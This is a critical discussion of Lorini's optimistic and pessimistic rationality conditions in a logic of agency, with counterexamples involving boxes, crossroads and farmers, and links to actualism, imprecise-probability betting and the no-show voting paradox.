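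The hypothesis also excludes beliefs about the agent's own action. If one world is plausible, so is another where she does the other action, so it rules out the automatic verdicts for an agent who has made up her mind. But she must then find it plausible that she will do something she is not allowed to choose. The optimist at the crossroads who has no belief about the other agent finds it plausible that she will stop, and so does not believe that she will be rational. In Gilboa's window example, a general version of φ5 would require a person who could jump to count jumping among her most plausible actions. The philosophers Bonanno cites think she should have no opinion about her present choice. Lorini's worlds include the agent's own action, so she must give the worlds where she jumps some rank, and φ5 places some of them among the most plausible.

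φ5 also does not cover facts that no one chooses. Suppose the hiker from the first example finds only two worlds plausible, one where she fords a low river (rank 4) and one where she takes the road and the river is high (rank 2). A pessimist may then ford the river, because she takes the road in the worst plausible world, even though fording a high river would be the worst result of all. Preventing this would require adding a similar hypothesis about the river, or treating the river as another agent that chooses to be high or low.

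φ5 is an assumption about one example. Lorini includes it neither in the axioms of the logic nor in the definitions of rationality, so whether the conditions can require cooperation depends on whether one adds it. Bonanno states a close counterpart for models in which a player is certain of her own choice. When she supposes that she acts differently, she must consider possible exactly the same actions by the others as before. The usual argument for this is that the players choose independently, so neither can change what the other does by changing her own choice.

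Bonanno doubts that the argument shows the player's beliefs to be irrational, because two actions can be correlated without either causing the other. In an example from Robert Aumann, one player knows that two others went to the same business school, but not what it teaches, and so expects them to act alike but cannot guess how. Most theorists accept this belief as reasonable. Wolfgang Spohn allows a player to hold the same kind of belief about herself and another player, because their actions may have a common cause. Bonanno concludes that such a belief may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

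This defends having the belief better than it defends acting on it. Aumann's third player is not choosing for either of the others, whereas the player in the prisoner's dilemma is choosing one of the two actions she believes are correlated. She gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. She prefers cooperating only because she compares the 2 she gets if both cooperate with the 1 she gets if both defect. She could accept that both players will probably act alike and still refuse to choose by that comparison.

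Li and colleagues define rationality in a way that avoids the comparison. They call a strategy (a plan of action for the whole game) irrational only if another strategy does strictly better against every possible choice by the others. This definition compares strategies with the others' choices held fixed, so cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma is irrational whatever the player believes. But the definition rules out less at a crossroads. In their example, two vehicles can move or wait at a junction, and moving immediately is not irrational because it may get the vehicle across. In Lorini's crossroads game, neither continuing nor stopping would be irrational by their definition, even for an agent who believes that the other will continue.

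Someone who agrees with Spohn can replace φ5 with the weaker requirement that the agent take each action open to her in at least one plausible world. This removes the automatic verdicts for an agent who has made up her mind, but still allows her to believe that the other will act as she does. An agent with only one option would still fail the pessimistic condition, so the definition would need an exception for her.

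## How the condition differs from maximax and maximin

At the crossroads, where each agent has two actions, Lorini's optimist does what maximax requires and his pessimist does what maximin requires. With three or more actions, the optimist still does what maximax requires, but the pessimist may choose actions that maximin forbids.

Other authors use "optimistic" and "pessimistic" to name the two rules themselves. In *Tropical Attitudes in Strategic Interactions under Ignorance*, Guarino and Ziegler (2021) study players who can rank outcomes and whose beliefs are simply sets of actions that their opponents might take. Their optimists follow maximax and their pessimists follow maximin. Readers familiar with this usage could easily mistake Lorini's pessimist for a follower of maximin.

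This comparison of the paper's conditions with maximax and maximin assumes that there are finitely many plausible worlds and that the agent does each of her actions in at least one of them. Every action a then has a best and a worst plausible world, whose ranks are written best(a) and worst(a). The second assumption also sets aside the odd verdicts for an agent who already believes that she will do a particular action.

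### Optimistic rationality is maximax

The complement of an action a contains every plausible world where the agent does something else. An optimist values the complement by its best world, so its value to her is the highest best(b) among the other actions b. She may choose a if best(a) is at least that high. This is the maximax rule, which requires best(a) ≥ best(b) for every other action b.

Suppose the hiker finds it equally plausible that the river is low or high, whichever route she takes. Fording could get her 4, and to an optimist not fording is worth only 3, so she may ford. Not taking the footbridge is worth 4, and so is not taking the road, so she may not take either. She must therefore ford the river, as she would if she followed maximax.

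The optimistic condition requires that, for every world in the complement, some a-world is at least as desirable. Each world in the complement belongs to exactly one other action, so the agent can check the condition one action at a time. She may therefore choose a if and only if a is at least as good as each other action by the optimistic comparison. This holds even when there are infinitely many plausible worlds and none is best.

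### Pessimistic rationality excludes at most one action

A pessimist values the complement of a by its worst world, so for her it is worth the lowest value of worst(b) among the other actions. She may choose a if worst(a) is at least as high as that. A single other action with an equally bad or worse worst case is enough. Maximin asks for much more:

- maximin: worst(a) ≥ worst(b) for every other action b;
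- pessimistic rationality: worst(a) ≥ worst(b) for some other action b.

With two actions, each has only one alternative, so "every" and "some" are equivalent and the pessimist follows maximin exactly. With three or more, any maximin choice meets the pessimistic condition, but other choices usually do too. The condition excludes an action only if its worst case is strictly worse than that of every other action.

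The condition can never exclude two actions at once. Suppose it excluded both a and b. Then some plausible a-world v would be less desirable than every plausible world where the agent does not do a, including every plausible b-world. Likewise, some plausible b-world u would be less desirable than every plausible a-world. So v would be less desirable than u, and u less desirable than v, which is impossible. This proof works for any number of plausible worlds and does not assume that each action has one.

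A pessimist with ten actions therefore has at least nine permissible choices. If two actions tie for the lowest worst case, she may choose any of the ten.

Under maximin the hiker had to take the road. Lorini's pessimist may not ford the river, but she may take either the road or the footbridge. This leniency seems harmless, because the footbridge gets her 3 if the river is low, and a reasonable person might think that worth the risk of getting 1.

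### Three known prizes

The leniency is harder to defend when there is no risk. Suppose an agent can take one of three boxes, and she knows they hold prizes of rank 0, 1 and 2. There are three plausible worlds, one for each box she might take.

| Action | Result | Worst result of not doing it | Best result of not doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 0 box | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Take the 1 box | 1 | 0 | 2 |
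| Take the 2 box | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin, maximax and optimistic rationality all require her to take the 2 box. Pessimistic rationality forbids her to take the 0 box, because anything else would be better, but it allows her to take the 1 box. The worst result of not taking the 1 box is 0, which she would get by taking the 0 box instead.

Taking the 1 box is strictly dominated, because the 2 box gives her more in every circumstance. Caution does not explain the choice, because she knows exactly what each box holds. With a hundred boxes of ranks 0 to 99, she could take any except the 0 box, so she could knowingly choose the 1 box when the 99 box was available.

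If she pessimistically compares taking the 2 box with taking the 1 box, she correctly finds the 2 box better. But the rationality condition uses only comparisons between an action and its own complement, and on those comparisons, taking each box is better than not taking it. She can't take both, and the condition gives her no way to decide between them.

Maximax and maximin both exclude strictly dominated options as long as the agent's beliefs about the circumstances do not depend on what she does. Suppose b does better than a in every circumstance she finds plausible. Then b does better than a in the circumstance where a does best, so best(b) is higher than best(a) and maximax excludes a. Likewise, b does better than a in the circumstance where b does worst, so worst(b) is higher than worst(a) and maximin excludes a. The optimistic condition also excludes a because it is equivalent to maximax,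 but the pessimistic condition may not.

### A third action at the crossroads

An extra action can also change the verdict on the actions that were there before. In the crossroads game, a pessimist with no belief about the other vehicle had to stop. Suppose the first vehicle can now also accelerate. If the other stops, accelerating gets her across, but she overshoots her turning and has to double back, which costs her as much time as stopping. If the other continues, they collide at a higher speed, which she likes even less than the ordinary collision. Her ranking is then:

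| | Other continues | Other stops |
|---|---|---|
| She continues | 0 | 2 |
| She stops | 1 | 1 |
| She accelerates | −1 | 1 |

The ranking still fits Lorini's description of the agents. Every world where she loses no time is above every world where she loses some, and every world with a collision is below every world without one. The four original worlds also keep their ranks.

If all six worlds are plausible, the worst cases are 0 for continuing, 1 for stopping and −1 for accelerating. Maximin still requires her to stop. The pessimistic condition now excludes only accelerating, which has replaced continuing as the action with the lowest worst case. She may therefore continue, even though the possible collision gives her the same reason not to as before.

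Accelerating is a poor option, because continuing does strictly better whether the other vehicle continues or stops. Yet having the option to accelerate allows a pessimist to continue, since "not continuing" now includes an outcome worse than a collision at ordinary speed.

Her beliefs about the other vehicle do not remove the problem. In the table, "worst ranks" gives the worst plausible result of continuing, stopping and accelerating, in that order.

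| Her belief about the other | Worst ranks | Maximin requires | The pessimistic condition allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, −1 | Stopping | Continuing or stopping |
| The other will stop | 2, 1, 1 | Continuing | Any of the three |
| The other will continue | 0, 1, −1 | Stopping | Continuing or stopping |

If she believes that the other will continue, she believes that she will collide if she continues but not if she stops, yet continuing is still pessimistically rational. If she believes that the other will stop, she can be sure of 2 by continuing, but stopping and accelerating tie for the lowest worst case, so the condition excludes no action. In the original two-action game, the same beliefs determined what she had to do.

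The new action doesn't affect the optimist. With no belief about the other player, she still has to continue, since only continuing could get her 2.

### Lorini's Proposition 14

Lorini thought that his conditions supported comparisons between single actions. In the preprint of February 2021, Proposition 14 states that the action a rational agent chooses is at least as good, by her own assessment, as each of the other actions she may choose. He states this for optimists and pessimists alike. With Rat_x for "she meets condition x", where x is either the optimistic or the pessimistic one, the claim is:

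(Rat_x ∧ play(a)) → for every action b, play(b) ⪯_x play(a).

He proves the optimistic half. Suppose an optimistically rational agent chooses a.

1. By the definition of optimistic rationality, a is at least as good as its complement. So for every plausible world u where she does not do a, there is a plausible world v where she does a and v is at least as desirable as u.
2. Take any other action b. An agent does only one action in each world, so every world where she does b is a world where she does not do a.
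3. By step 1, every plausible b-world therefore has a plausible a-world at least as desirable.
4. By the optimistic comparison, a is therefore at least as good as b.

This proof is correct. For the pessimistic half, the preprint has only a remark that an analogous proof works. The analogous proof would start like this:

1. By the definition of pessimistic rationality, for every plausible world v where she does a, there is a plausible world u where she does not do a and u is no more desirable than v.
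2. Take any other action b. To show that a is at least as good as b, one has to find, for each such v, a plausible *b-world* that is no more desirable.

Step 1 does not supply one. The world u is in the complement of a, but she may be doing some third action c there. This problem did not arise in the optimistic proof because the definition applied to every world in the complement, including the b-worlds. In the pessimistic proof, the definition requires only that the complement contain some suitable world.

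Because of this gap, the boxes give a counterexample to Proposition 14. Let w0, w1 and w2 be equally plausible worlds of rank 0, 1 and 2, none of which the agent can rule out. She takes the 0 box in w0, the 1 box in w1 and the 2 box in w2. She is pessimistically rational at w1, because w0 is a plausible world where she doesn't take the 1 box, and it is less desirable than w1. By Proposition 14, taking the 1 box should then be at least as good as taking the 2 box. But w2 is the only plausible world where she takes the 2 box, and it is more desirable than w1.

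These three worlds satisfy all the constraints of the logic. The constraint that no agent's choice can take away another's holds trivially when there is only one agent. It still holds with a second agent who does the same thing in all three worlds, because every combination of actions that the first agent considers possible occurs in one of them.

The counterexample uses only Lorini's definitions from the preprint. The journal version appeared online two months later, and its wording may differ.

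The definition does imply a weaker claim about pessimists. If a pessimistically rational agent chooses a, then a is at least as good as *some* other action. When there are only two actions, as in Lorini's one worked example, this implies the pessimistic half of Proposition 14, which may be why the error is easy to miss. Lorini cites Proposition 14 in the proof of his next result, a theorem about equilibrium.

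### Comparing actions one at a time

The pairwise condition repairs the definition by building Proposition 14 into it. It requires the chosen action to be at least as good as each other action taken singly. In symbols, with B̂ again for "in at least one plausible world":

for all actions a and b, (play(a) ∧ B̂ play(b)) → (play(b) ⪯_x play(a)).

This changes nothing for an optimist, because her condition already amounts to it. For a pessimist, it gives maximin. She can no longer take the 1 box, because she has to compare it with the 2 box. She also has to stop at the crossroads if she has no belief about the other vehicle, whether or not she can accelerate.

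The condition needs the clause B̂ play(b) because the pessimistic comparison ranks an action with no plausible worlds above any action that has some. Suppose the list of actions includes "reverse", but the agent believes she will not reverse. Without the clause, reversing would rank above every action she might plausibly do, so she could not rationally choose any of them.

The clause also means that the vehicle with failed brakes is no longer irrational for continuing, since there is no other plausible action to compare it with. A remaining fault is that a pessimist may choose any action that she does in no plausible world.

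*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021), which Lorini co-wrote, uses a definition of this pairwise kind but doesn't present it as a correction of the earlier one. The paper's subject is different, a logic of how one agent persuades or deceives another, but its two types of rational agent are again an optimist and a pessimist.

The paper's agents evaluate histories, which are endless sequences of everyone's actions from some moment on. Each agent likes one thing and dislikes another. A history is good for her if she gets what she likes and avoids what she dislikes, bad if she does neither, and neutral if she does only one of the two. She regards each history that she can't rule out as either plausible or not, with no degrees in between.

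A pessimist who chooses a is rational, according to Bonnet and colleagues, if two things are true of every other action b that is available to her:

- if a could plausibly turn out neutral, then b could plausibly turn out neutral or bad;
- if a could plausibly turn out bad, then b could plausibly turn out bad.

No third requirement covers the case where a could turn out good, because nothing can be better than good. Together, the two requirements mean that the worst plausible result of a is at least as good as the worst plausible result of b. For an optimist, the requirements are reversed. If b could plausibly turn out neutral, then a could plausibly turn out neutral or good, and if b could plausibly turn out good, so could a.

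By their Proposition 2, an agent is optimistically rational if and only if her actual choice is one of the available actions with the highest best value over plausible histories. She is pessimistically rational if and only if it is one of those with the highest worst value. These conditions are maximax and maximin, restricted to histories the agent finds plausible.

The three boxes fit this framework, with 0 as bad, 1 as neutral and 2 as good. Taking the 1 box, which gives a neutral result, would be rational only if the 2 box could turn out neutral or bad. The agent knows it can't, so she has to take the 2 box.

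Proposition 2 depends on a small convention that Bonnet and colleagues leave unstated. They assume that for every action an agent can choose, there is a history she can't rule out in which she chooses it, but not that any such history is plausible. So an available action may have no best or worst plausible history. Their definitions treat such an action as if it had a good worst result for a pessimist and a bad best result for an optimist. On that reading the proposition is correct, but a pessimist may then choose any available action if she finds it implausible that she will take it, as under the pairwise condition above.

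Bonnet and colleagues prove that an agent who can only do nothing is both optimistically and pessimistically rational for doing so, since there is no other action to compare it with. In the running example, John takes pills that he believes will cure his back pain, until his wife Ann finds out that they are addictive and hides them. He can then only go without, so he is rational in both senses.

### When the list of actions changes

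Maximax and maximin score each action only by its own plausible results, so the action with the highest score still has the highest score when other actions are removed from the list. Both rules therefore satisfy what economists call contraction consistency and Amartya Sen named property alpha, which requires that an option acceptable in a larger set also be acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. In Sen's illustration, if the world champion in some game is a Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan.

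Lorini's pessimist violates property alpha. She may continue when she can continue, stop or accelerate, but not when she can only continue or stop. Likewise, she may take the 1 box from a set of three, but not after someone removes the 0 box. In both cases, the option itself, what she believes will follow from it and how much she wants that stay the same.

Adding actions can make a choice rational for a pessimist, but if she had at least two to begin with, it never makes a rational choice irrational. If a was at least as good as some other action b, it still is, because b remains available. So if she may take the 1 box, adding another box can't make it irrational to take it, whatever the new box contains. Under maximin, by contrast, adding a better option can make an old choice unacceptable, but adding a worse one can't make an unacceptable choice acceptable.

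Some violations of property alpha are reasonable. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, characterise a rule that selects the second largest item when one item is larger than all the others, and otherwise selects the largest items. Lahiri (2000), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Choosing The Second Best*, describes the motive as politeness, since a person may forgo her claim to a unique best outcome, and adds that altruism can lead to similar behaviour. Suppose a guest who follows this rule is offered slices of cake of sizes 1, 2 and 3. She takes the slice of size 2. If the host removes the largest slice, size 2 becomes the largest, so she takes size 1.

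Lorini's pessimist never chooses the action with the worst worst case unless another action's is as bad, but may choose any of the others. This condition is close to a mirror image of the polite guest's rule, which forbids taking the largest slice unless another is as large. The guest's rule also determines which slice she takes instead.

The guest also has a reason to care what else is on the plate, because taking a slice of size 2 is greedy if it is the largest and modest otherwise. In Lorini's framework this difference belongs in the desirability ranking. Each world specifies which slices were on offer, so a polite agent can give a lower rank to worlds where she takes the largest one. But the first agent at the crossroads ranks the four original worlds the same way before and after accelerating becomes possible, so having a third action hasn't changed how she feels about continuing.

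Because the condition depends on the list of actions, the pessimist's verdicts also depend on how finely someone describes those actions. In the original crossroads case, she can continue or stop and has no belief about the other vehicle. Suppose we divide "continue" into "continue with the radio on" and "continue with the radio off". She doesn't care about the radio, so both have a worst case of 0, and neither is worse than every other action. The pessimistic condition then excludes nothing, and she may continue. Dividing any excluded action into two equally bad versions makes it acceptable in the same way. Maximin requires her to stop under either description.

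Applying the pessimistic condition repeatedly, each time to the actions that remain, sometimes gives the same result as maximin. With the three boxes, the first application excludes the 0 box and the second excludes the 1 box, leaving only the 2 box. At the crossroads, the agent would discard accelerating, then continuing, and would have to stop. But the procedure halts whenever two actions tie for the lowest worst case. With two 0 boxes, a 1 box and a 2 box, the first application excludes nothing, so she may still take a 0 box.

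### The condition as a minimal test

A defender of Lorini's definition can reply that it is meant only to rule out one kind of mistake, not to pick out the best action. Many theories of rational choice only rule out mistakes. An agent who is indifferent between two options may choose either, and her preferences do not explain why she chose one over the other.

One merit of the pessimistic condition as a ban is that it never rules out a maximin choice when there are at least two actions and each has a plausible world. A pessimist who violates it has chosen the one action that could turn out worse than anything her other actions could lead to, which someone who judges by worst cases would call a mistake.

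However, the appeal to indifference does not cover the troublesome cases. The agent with three boxes knows what the 1 box and the 2 box contain and easily ranks one above the other, yet she may still take the worse one.

Li and colleagues, again including Lorini, describe their condition as a minimal notion of rationality. It excludes only strictly dominated strategies, but it does rule this out. They count a group's joint plan as rational if no member's part of it is strictly dominated. In the box example, their condition excludes both the 0 box and the 1 box.

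At the original crossroads, however, their condition allows continuing, which Lorini's pessimist may not do. The pessimistic condition is therefore neither weaker nor stronger than theirs in general. The pessimistic condition forbids an undominated action when there are two actions and allows a dominated one when there are three, which makes it hard to regard as the minimum that any rational agent should meet.

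Adding the dominance test to the pessimistic condition as a second requirement would settle the case of the boxes but not the crossroads. Continuing is not strictly dominated there, even when accelerating is possible, so a pessimist with no belief about the other vehicle could still continue.

The two conditions also differ greatly in strength, although Lorini writes them in the same form. With a hundred boxes of different known ranks, the optimistic condition allows one choice and the pessimistic condition allows ninety-nine. If a population of pessimists behaved less predictably than a population of optimists under these conditions, the cause would be the weaker condition, not pessimism. Maximin is just as pessimistic, and under it everyone would take the best box.

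The weak condition also supports few inferences. If an observer knows that an agent is pessimistically rational and sees her choose a, he can conclude that she considers a no worse than some other action, but he cannot tell which one. If he knows her beliefs and desires, he can rule out at most one action when predicting her choice. Bonnet and colleagues need stronger inferences for their account of persuasion, in which one agent changes another's beliefs so that the second has only one rational choice left.

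## What abstaining is compared with

Lorini's agents compare an action with its complement, which covers everything else they might do. In ordinary speech, "not doing it" can also mean something narrower. Someone who decides against buying a house may stay where she is or buy her second choice.

Suppose a farmer can plant wheat or melons in a field, or leave it fallow and collect a fixed payment. She finds both a dry season and a wet season plausible, whichever option she chooses.

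| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1 | 4 |
| Melons | 0 | 5 |
| Fallow | 2 | 2 |

"Not planting wheat" can mean three things here:

- the complement of planting wheat, which is planting melons or leaving the field fallow;
- doing nothing, which is leaving the field fallow;
- whatever the farmer would in fact do if she did not plant wheat, which could be either.

Whether she may plant wheat depends on which of these she compares it with.

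| Wheat compared with | Worst and best of the alternative | May a pessimist plant wheat? | May an optimist plant wheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its complement | 0, 5 | Yes | No |
| Doing nothing | 2, 2 | No | Yes |
| What she would otherwise do, if that is melons | 0, 5 | Yes | No |
| What she would otherwise do, if that is nothing | 2, 2 | No | Yes |

Wheat could leave her with as little as 1. A pessimist accepts wheat when melons are among the alternatives, because melons could leave her with 0. She does not accept it when the only alternative is a sure 2. For an optimist, the 4 she could get from wheat is better than a sure 2 but worse than the 5 she could get from melons.

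### Larger comparison sets

An optimist never judges an option worse because it has extra possibilities, and a pessimist never judges it better. Adding alternatives to the comparison set can therefore make an optimist's test harder but never easier, and the reverse is true for a pessimist.

The complement contains all the alternatives, so comparing an option with it is the hardest test for an optimist and the easiest for a pessimist. An optimist who meets Lorini's condition would also pass a test against doing nothing, or against whatever she would otherwise do. A pessimist who passes either of those tests also meets Lorini's condition, but she can meet it and still fail both, as the farmer does with wheat if she would otherwise leave the field fallow.

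If the farmer always compares an action with leaving the field fallow, the optimist's test is weaker than the pessimist's. An optimist may plant wheat or melons, since either could get her more than 2, even though melons could get her the most. A pessimist may not plant either. The verdict on wheat also doesn't depend on whether melons are available, whereas under Lorini's pessimistic condition it does.

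### Which action counts as doing nothing

Always comparing a choice with doing nothing requires an action that counts as doing nothing. Bonnet and colleagues include such an action, "skip", but they compare an agent's choice with each of the other available actions, not just "skip".

At the crossroads it is unclear which action this would be. Leaving the first vehicle's controls alone means continuing if it is already moving, and stopping if it is waiting at the line. For a pessimist with no belief about the other vehicle, the worst result of continuing is 0 and the worst result of stopping is 1.

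- If doing nothing means continuing, she may stop, because 1 is better than 0. She may also continue, because continuing is as good as itself.
- If doing nothing means stopping, she may stop but not continue.

So her verdict on continuing depends on whether the vehicle was already moving, even if she ranks the four worlds the same in both cases. The complement avoids this problem because it treats continuing and stopping alike.

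### What the agent would otherwise do

Lorini's definitions of rationality do not mention what an agent would do instead, but his notion of conditional belief comes close. In his logic, an agent would believe A on learning B if A holds in all the most plausible worlds where B is true. The farmer could therefore look at the most plausible worlds where she does not plant wheat. If she leaves the field fallow in all of them, she would compare planting wheat with leaving the field fallow.

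This would also help when an agent is already sure what she will do. If the farmer plants wheat in every plausible world, there are no plausible worlds where she does not, and Lorini's conditions give their automatic verdicts. But there may still be a most plausible world among those where she does not plant wheat, even if it is less plausible than the worlds where she does.

But what the farmer would conclude from learning that she had not planted wheat may differ from what would happen if she decided against it. She might conclude that the merchant had run out of seed and that the field was fallow, whereas if she decided against wheat, she might plant melons.

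Moral philosophers have argued about whether what an agent would do should matter at all. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) introduced in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. There are three possible results:

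1. If she agrees and reviews it, the student gets a first-rate job.
2. If she declines, someone else gives the student mediocre comments, and the student gets a second-rate job.
3. If she agrees and does not review it, the student gets no job.

Procrastinate could agree and then write the review. But if she agreed, she would never write it, and only her own later choice would prevent her.

Actualists think she ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she can perform. Both sides accept that she can write the review, but they disagree about whether her own future failure should count when she decides what to do now.

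A possibilist judges agreeing by the best that could follow. An optimist in Lorini's sense does the same but considers only plausible worlds. If Procrastinate believes that she would not write the review, the only plausible result of agreeing is that the student gets no job, so she must decline whether she is an optimist or a pessimist. Lorini's agents therefore take their expected failures into account, as actualists recommend. If she finds it equally plausible that she would and would not write the review, she must agree if she is an optimist and decline if she is a pessimist.

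One objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst possible outcome. Suppose the student will take his own life if he gets no job. Possibilists say Procrastinate still ought to agree, even though she would then not write the review and the student would die. They reply that she is unconditionally obligated to agree and write the review, but may also be conditionally obligated to decline, given that she would not write it.

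An objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. On this view, Procrastinate has no obligation to help the student simply because she is disposed not to. Actualism can even imply that someone ought to do something seriously wrong. The same encyclopedia entry describes a murderer who will kill ten people later if he kills no one now, but no one later if he kills one person now. He could easily kill no one at either time, yet actualism implies that he ought to kill one person now.

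Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended a form of actualism in their 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they distinguish evaluating options from selecting the right set of options to compare. They think the right set depends on the question one wants to answer. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and then write the review if the options are whole courses of action.

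She can't both decline the review and agree to write it, which seems to be a refutation. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that she can still do everything she ought to do. She ought to decline only because she would not write the review after agreeing. If she did agree and write it, she would have no obligation to decline.

### The lumping problem

Jackson and Pargetter's view has a problem with the choice of comparison set that closely resembles the problem with Lorini's pessimistic condition. Suppose someone can go to work, gamble at home, or kill someone at home, in order from best to worst. He would kill someone if he did not go to work, and also if he did not gamble. Gambling is then better than not gambling, so if those are the options, Jackson and Pargetter's view implies that he ought to gamble, although he could go to work instead.

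Critics call this the lumping problem, because "not gambling" covers both going to work and killing someone. With ranks of 2 for work, 1 for gambling and 0 for killing, his options have the same structure as the three boxes with known prizes. Lorini's pessimist may therefore gamble, just as she may take the 1 box.

Not gambling can mean doing any of several things, and the two comparisons judge it by different ones. Jackson and Pargetter use the action the agent would actually perform if he did not gamble. If he would go to work, not gambling becomes the better option, and they no longer recommend gambling. A pessimist in Lorini's sense uses the worst result she finds plausible, so she may still gamble as long as killing someone is among the actions she finds plausible, even if she would in fact go to work.

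According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics propose that an obligatory act must be better not only than its negation but also than the agent's other options, except those that go beyond the call of duty. The pairwise condition repairs Lorini's definition in a similar way. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that, when all three options are on the list, their view does require the agent to go to work. But he then has two recommendations and needs to know which to follow.

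Participants in this debate usually assume that there is a fact about what the agent would do, not just about what she might do. *Probabilism* proposes a solution that allows for an open future. If the farmer might do several things instead of planting wheat, and there is no fact about which she would do, there is no single alternative to compare wheat with. She could compare it with all of them together, but then the optimist and the pessimist again need a rule for judging a set of alternatives.

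### Gambles and the option of doing nothing

For a bet, doing nothing is easy to identify, since it means keeping one's money. In his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of betting for agents who cannot settle on a single probability for each event. Such an agent may have a range of probabilities, and a gamble's expected value depends on which of them she uses. The lowest of these expected values is the gamble's lower prevision, and the highest is its upper prevision. She accepts a gamble only if its lower prevision is above zero, the value of doing nothing.

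Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and the agent thinks the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. The ticket's expected value is then between $3 and $6. Someone offers to buy or sell these tickets at $5 each.

| | Expected gain if rain has probability 0.3 | Expected gain if rain has probability 0.6 | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at $5 | −$2 | $1 | −$2 |
| Sell at $5 | $2 | −$1 | −$1 |
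| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She would buy the ticket at any price below $3 and sell it at any price above $6, but between those prices she does neither. An agent who was certain that the probability was 0.45 would value the ticket at $4.50, and so would sell at $5.

The rule is a pessimistic test that always compares a gamble with doing nothing. It uses expected values, so it takes account of the sizes of the gains, which Lorini's agents ignore. But if the agent could not rule out any probability between 0 and 1, a gamble's lowest expected value would be the value of its worst outcome. Apart from ties, she would then decide as the pessimistic farmer does when comparing each crop with leaving the field fallow.

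Comparing each action with its complement would give a different result. Not selling includes buying, so its lowest expected gain is −$2. The lowest expected gain from selling is −$1, so a pessimist could sell, even though doing nothing would avoid any expected loss. She still could not buy, because the lowest expected gain is −$2 from buying and −$1 from not buying.

The economist Truman Bewley reached a similar rule in *Knightian Decision Theory*, a discussion paper from 1986. His agent also has a set of probabilities, and she prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Many pairs of options are therefore incomparable. Bewley added the inertia assumption that she keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative.

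If she has no ticket, she does not buy one at $5 under inertia, just as under Walley's rule. If she already owns one, she doesn't sell it for $5, because it would be worth $6 on average if the probability of rain were 0.6. Two people with the same beliefs and values can therefore act differently at the same price because one happened to start with a ticket.

An owner who compared the two options by their lowest expected values would sell, because the ticket's lowest expected value is $3 and the cash is worth $5 under every probability. She would be evaluating each option separately, as Lorini's agents do, while Bewley's agent compares the options under one probability at a time. The two methods agree when the status quo is certain, as it is for someone with no ticket.

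Refusing gambles one at a time can also make the agent miss a sure gain. Suppose she can buy the rain ticket for $3.50 and another ticket, which pays $10 if it does not rain, for $4.50. The second ticket's expected value is between $4 and $7. Each ticket costs more than its lowest expected value, so she refuses both. Together they cost $8 and are certain to pay $10, so she would accept them as a package. Her choice therefore depends on whether the seller offers them separately.

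### Voters who stay at home

For a voter, doing nothing means not casting a ballot. Under some voting rules, this can get her a result she prefers, which political scientists call the no-show paradox. When an election can end in a tie, whether she gains by staying home may depend on whether she judges the tied candidates by the best or the worst of them.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, compete for one seat. Each voter ranks all three. The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the voter's second choice. Whichever remaining candidate has more ballots wins. If two candidates tie for the fewest first places, a lottery decides which one drops out.

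Three voters rank the candidates B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. The rest rank them A, B, C. The table shows what happens when there are two, three or four voters in this last group.

| Voters who rank A, B, C | First places for A, B, C | Who drops out | Who can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | A | B (5 to 4 against C) |
| 3 | 3, 3, 4 | A or B | B (6 to 4 against C) or C (7 to 3 against A) |
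| 4 | 4, 3, 4 | B | C (7 to 4 against A) |

Suppose a voter ranks the candidates A, B, C and knows how everyone else will vote. When two others share her ranking, B wins if she stays home, and B or C wins if she votes. A pessimist does better by staying home, because voting makes it possible for C to win. An optimist finds voting and staying home equally good, because the best possible winner is B either way.

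When three others share her ranking, B or C wins if she stays home, and C wins if she votes. An optimist now does better by staying home, because B could then win. A pessimist finds voting and staying home equally good, because C could win either way.

In both cases, her vote helps her favourite, A, at the expense of B. B could beat C in the last round but A cannot, so her vote helps C, her least favourite, to win.

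Staying home is still not always her best option. In the second case, she could put B first, giving B four first places to A's three. A would drop out and B would beat C by 7 to 4. A pessimist prefers this to staying home because it rules out C. The paradox requires only that honest voting be worse than staying home, even if a dishonest ballot would be better than both. A full comparison with the complement would include the dishonest ballots.

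Under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and whoever has the most votes wins, neither an optimist nor a pessimist can gain by staying home instead of voting for her favourite, as long as the other votes stay the same. Her vote can have only three effects:

1. It leaves the set of winners unchanged, so she is no worse off.
2. It makes her favourite the only winner, which is the best possible result for her.
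3. It adds her favourite to a tie. The best winner is then her favourite, and the worst winner is the same as before.

This no longer holds if other voters react to what she does. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (2010) gives a three-candidate example in which people vote one after another, and one voter prefers the result of abstaining to every result he could get by voting for a candidate. The paper also points out that predicting such elections requires the voters' utilities as well as their rankings. A voter who ranks the candidates A, B, C may prefer a tie between A and C to a win for B, or the reverse, depending on how much she likes each. An optimist always prefers the tie, and a pessimist always prefers B.

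The fault in the three-candidate election might seem to be that B is eliminated, since B would beat either of the others head to head in all three rows of the table. A voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects such a candidate whenever there is one. Any such rule would elect B in every row, so this voter would never gain by staying home.

But Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that these rules have the same problem in other elections. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) found the exact number of voters at which it becomes unavoidable. The result for rules that always choose a single winner is:

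- With at least four candidates and at least 12 voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule has some election in which a voter would get a better result by staying home.
- With four candidates and at most 11 voters, there is a Condorcet-consistent rule under which this never happens.

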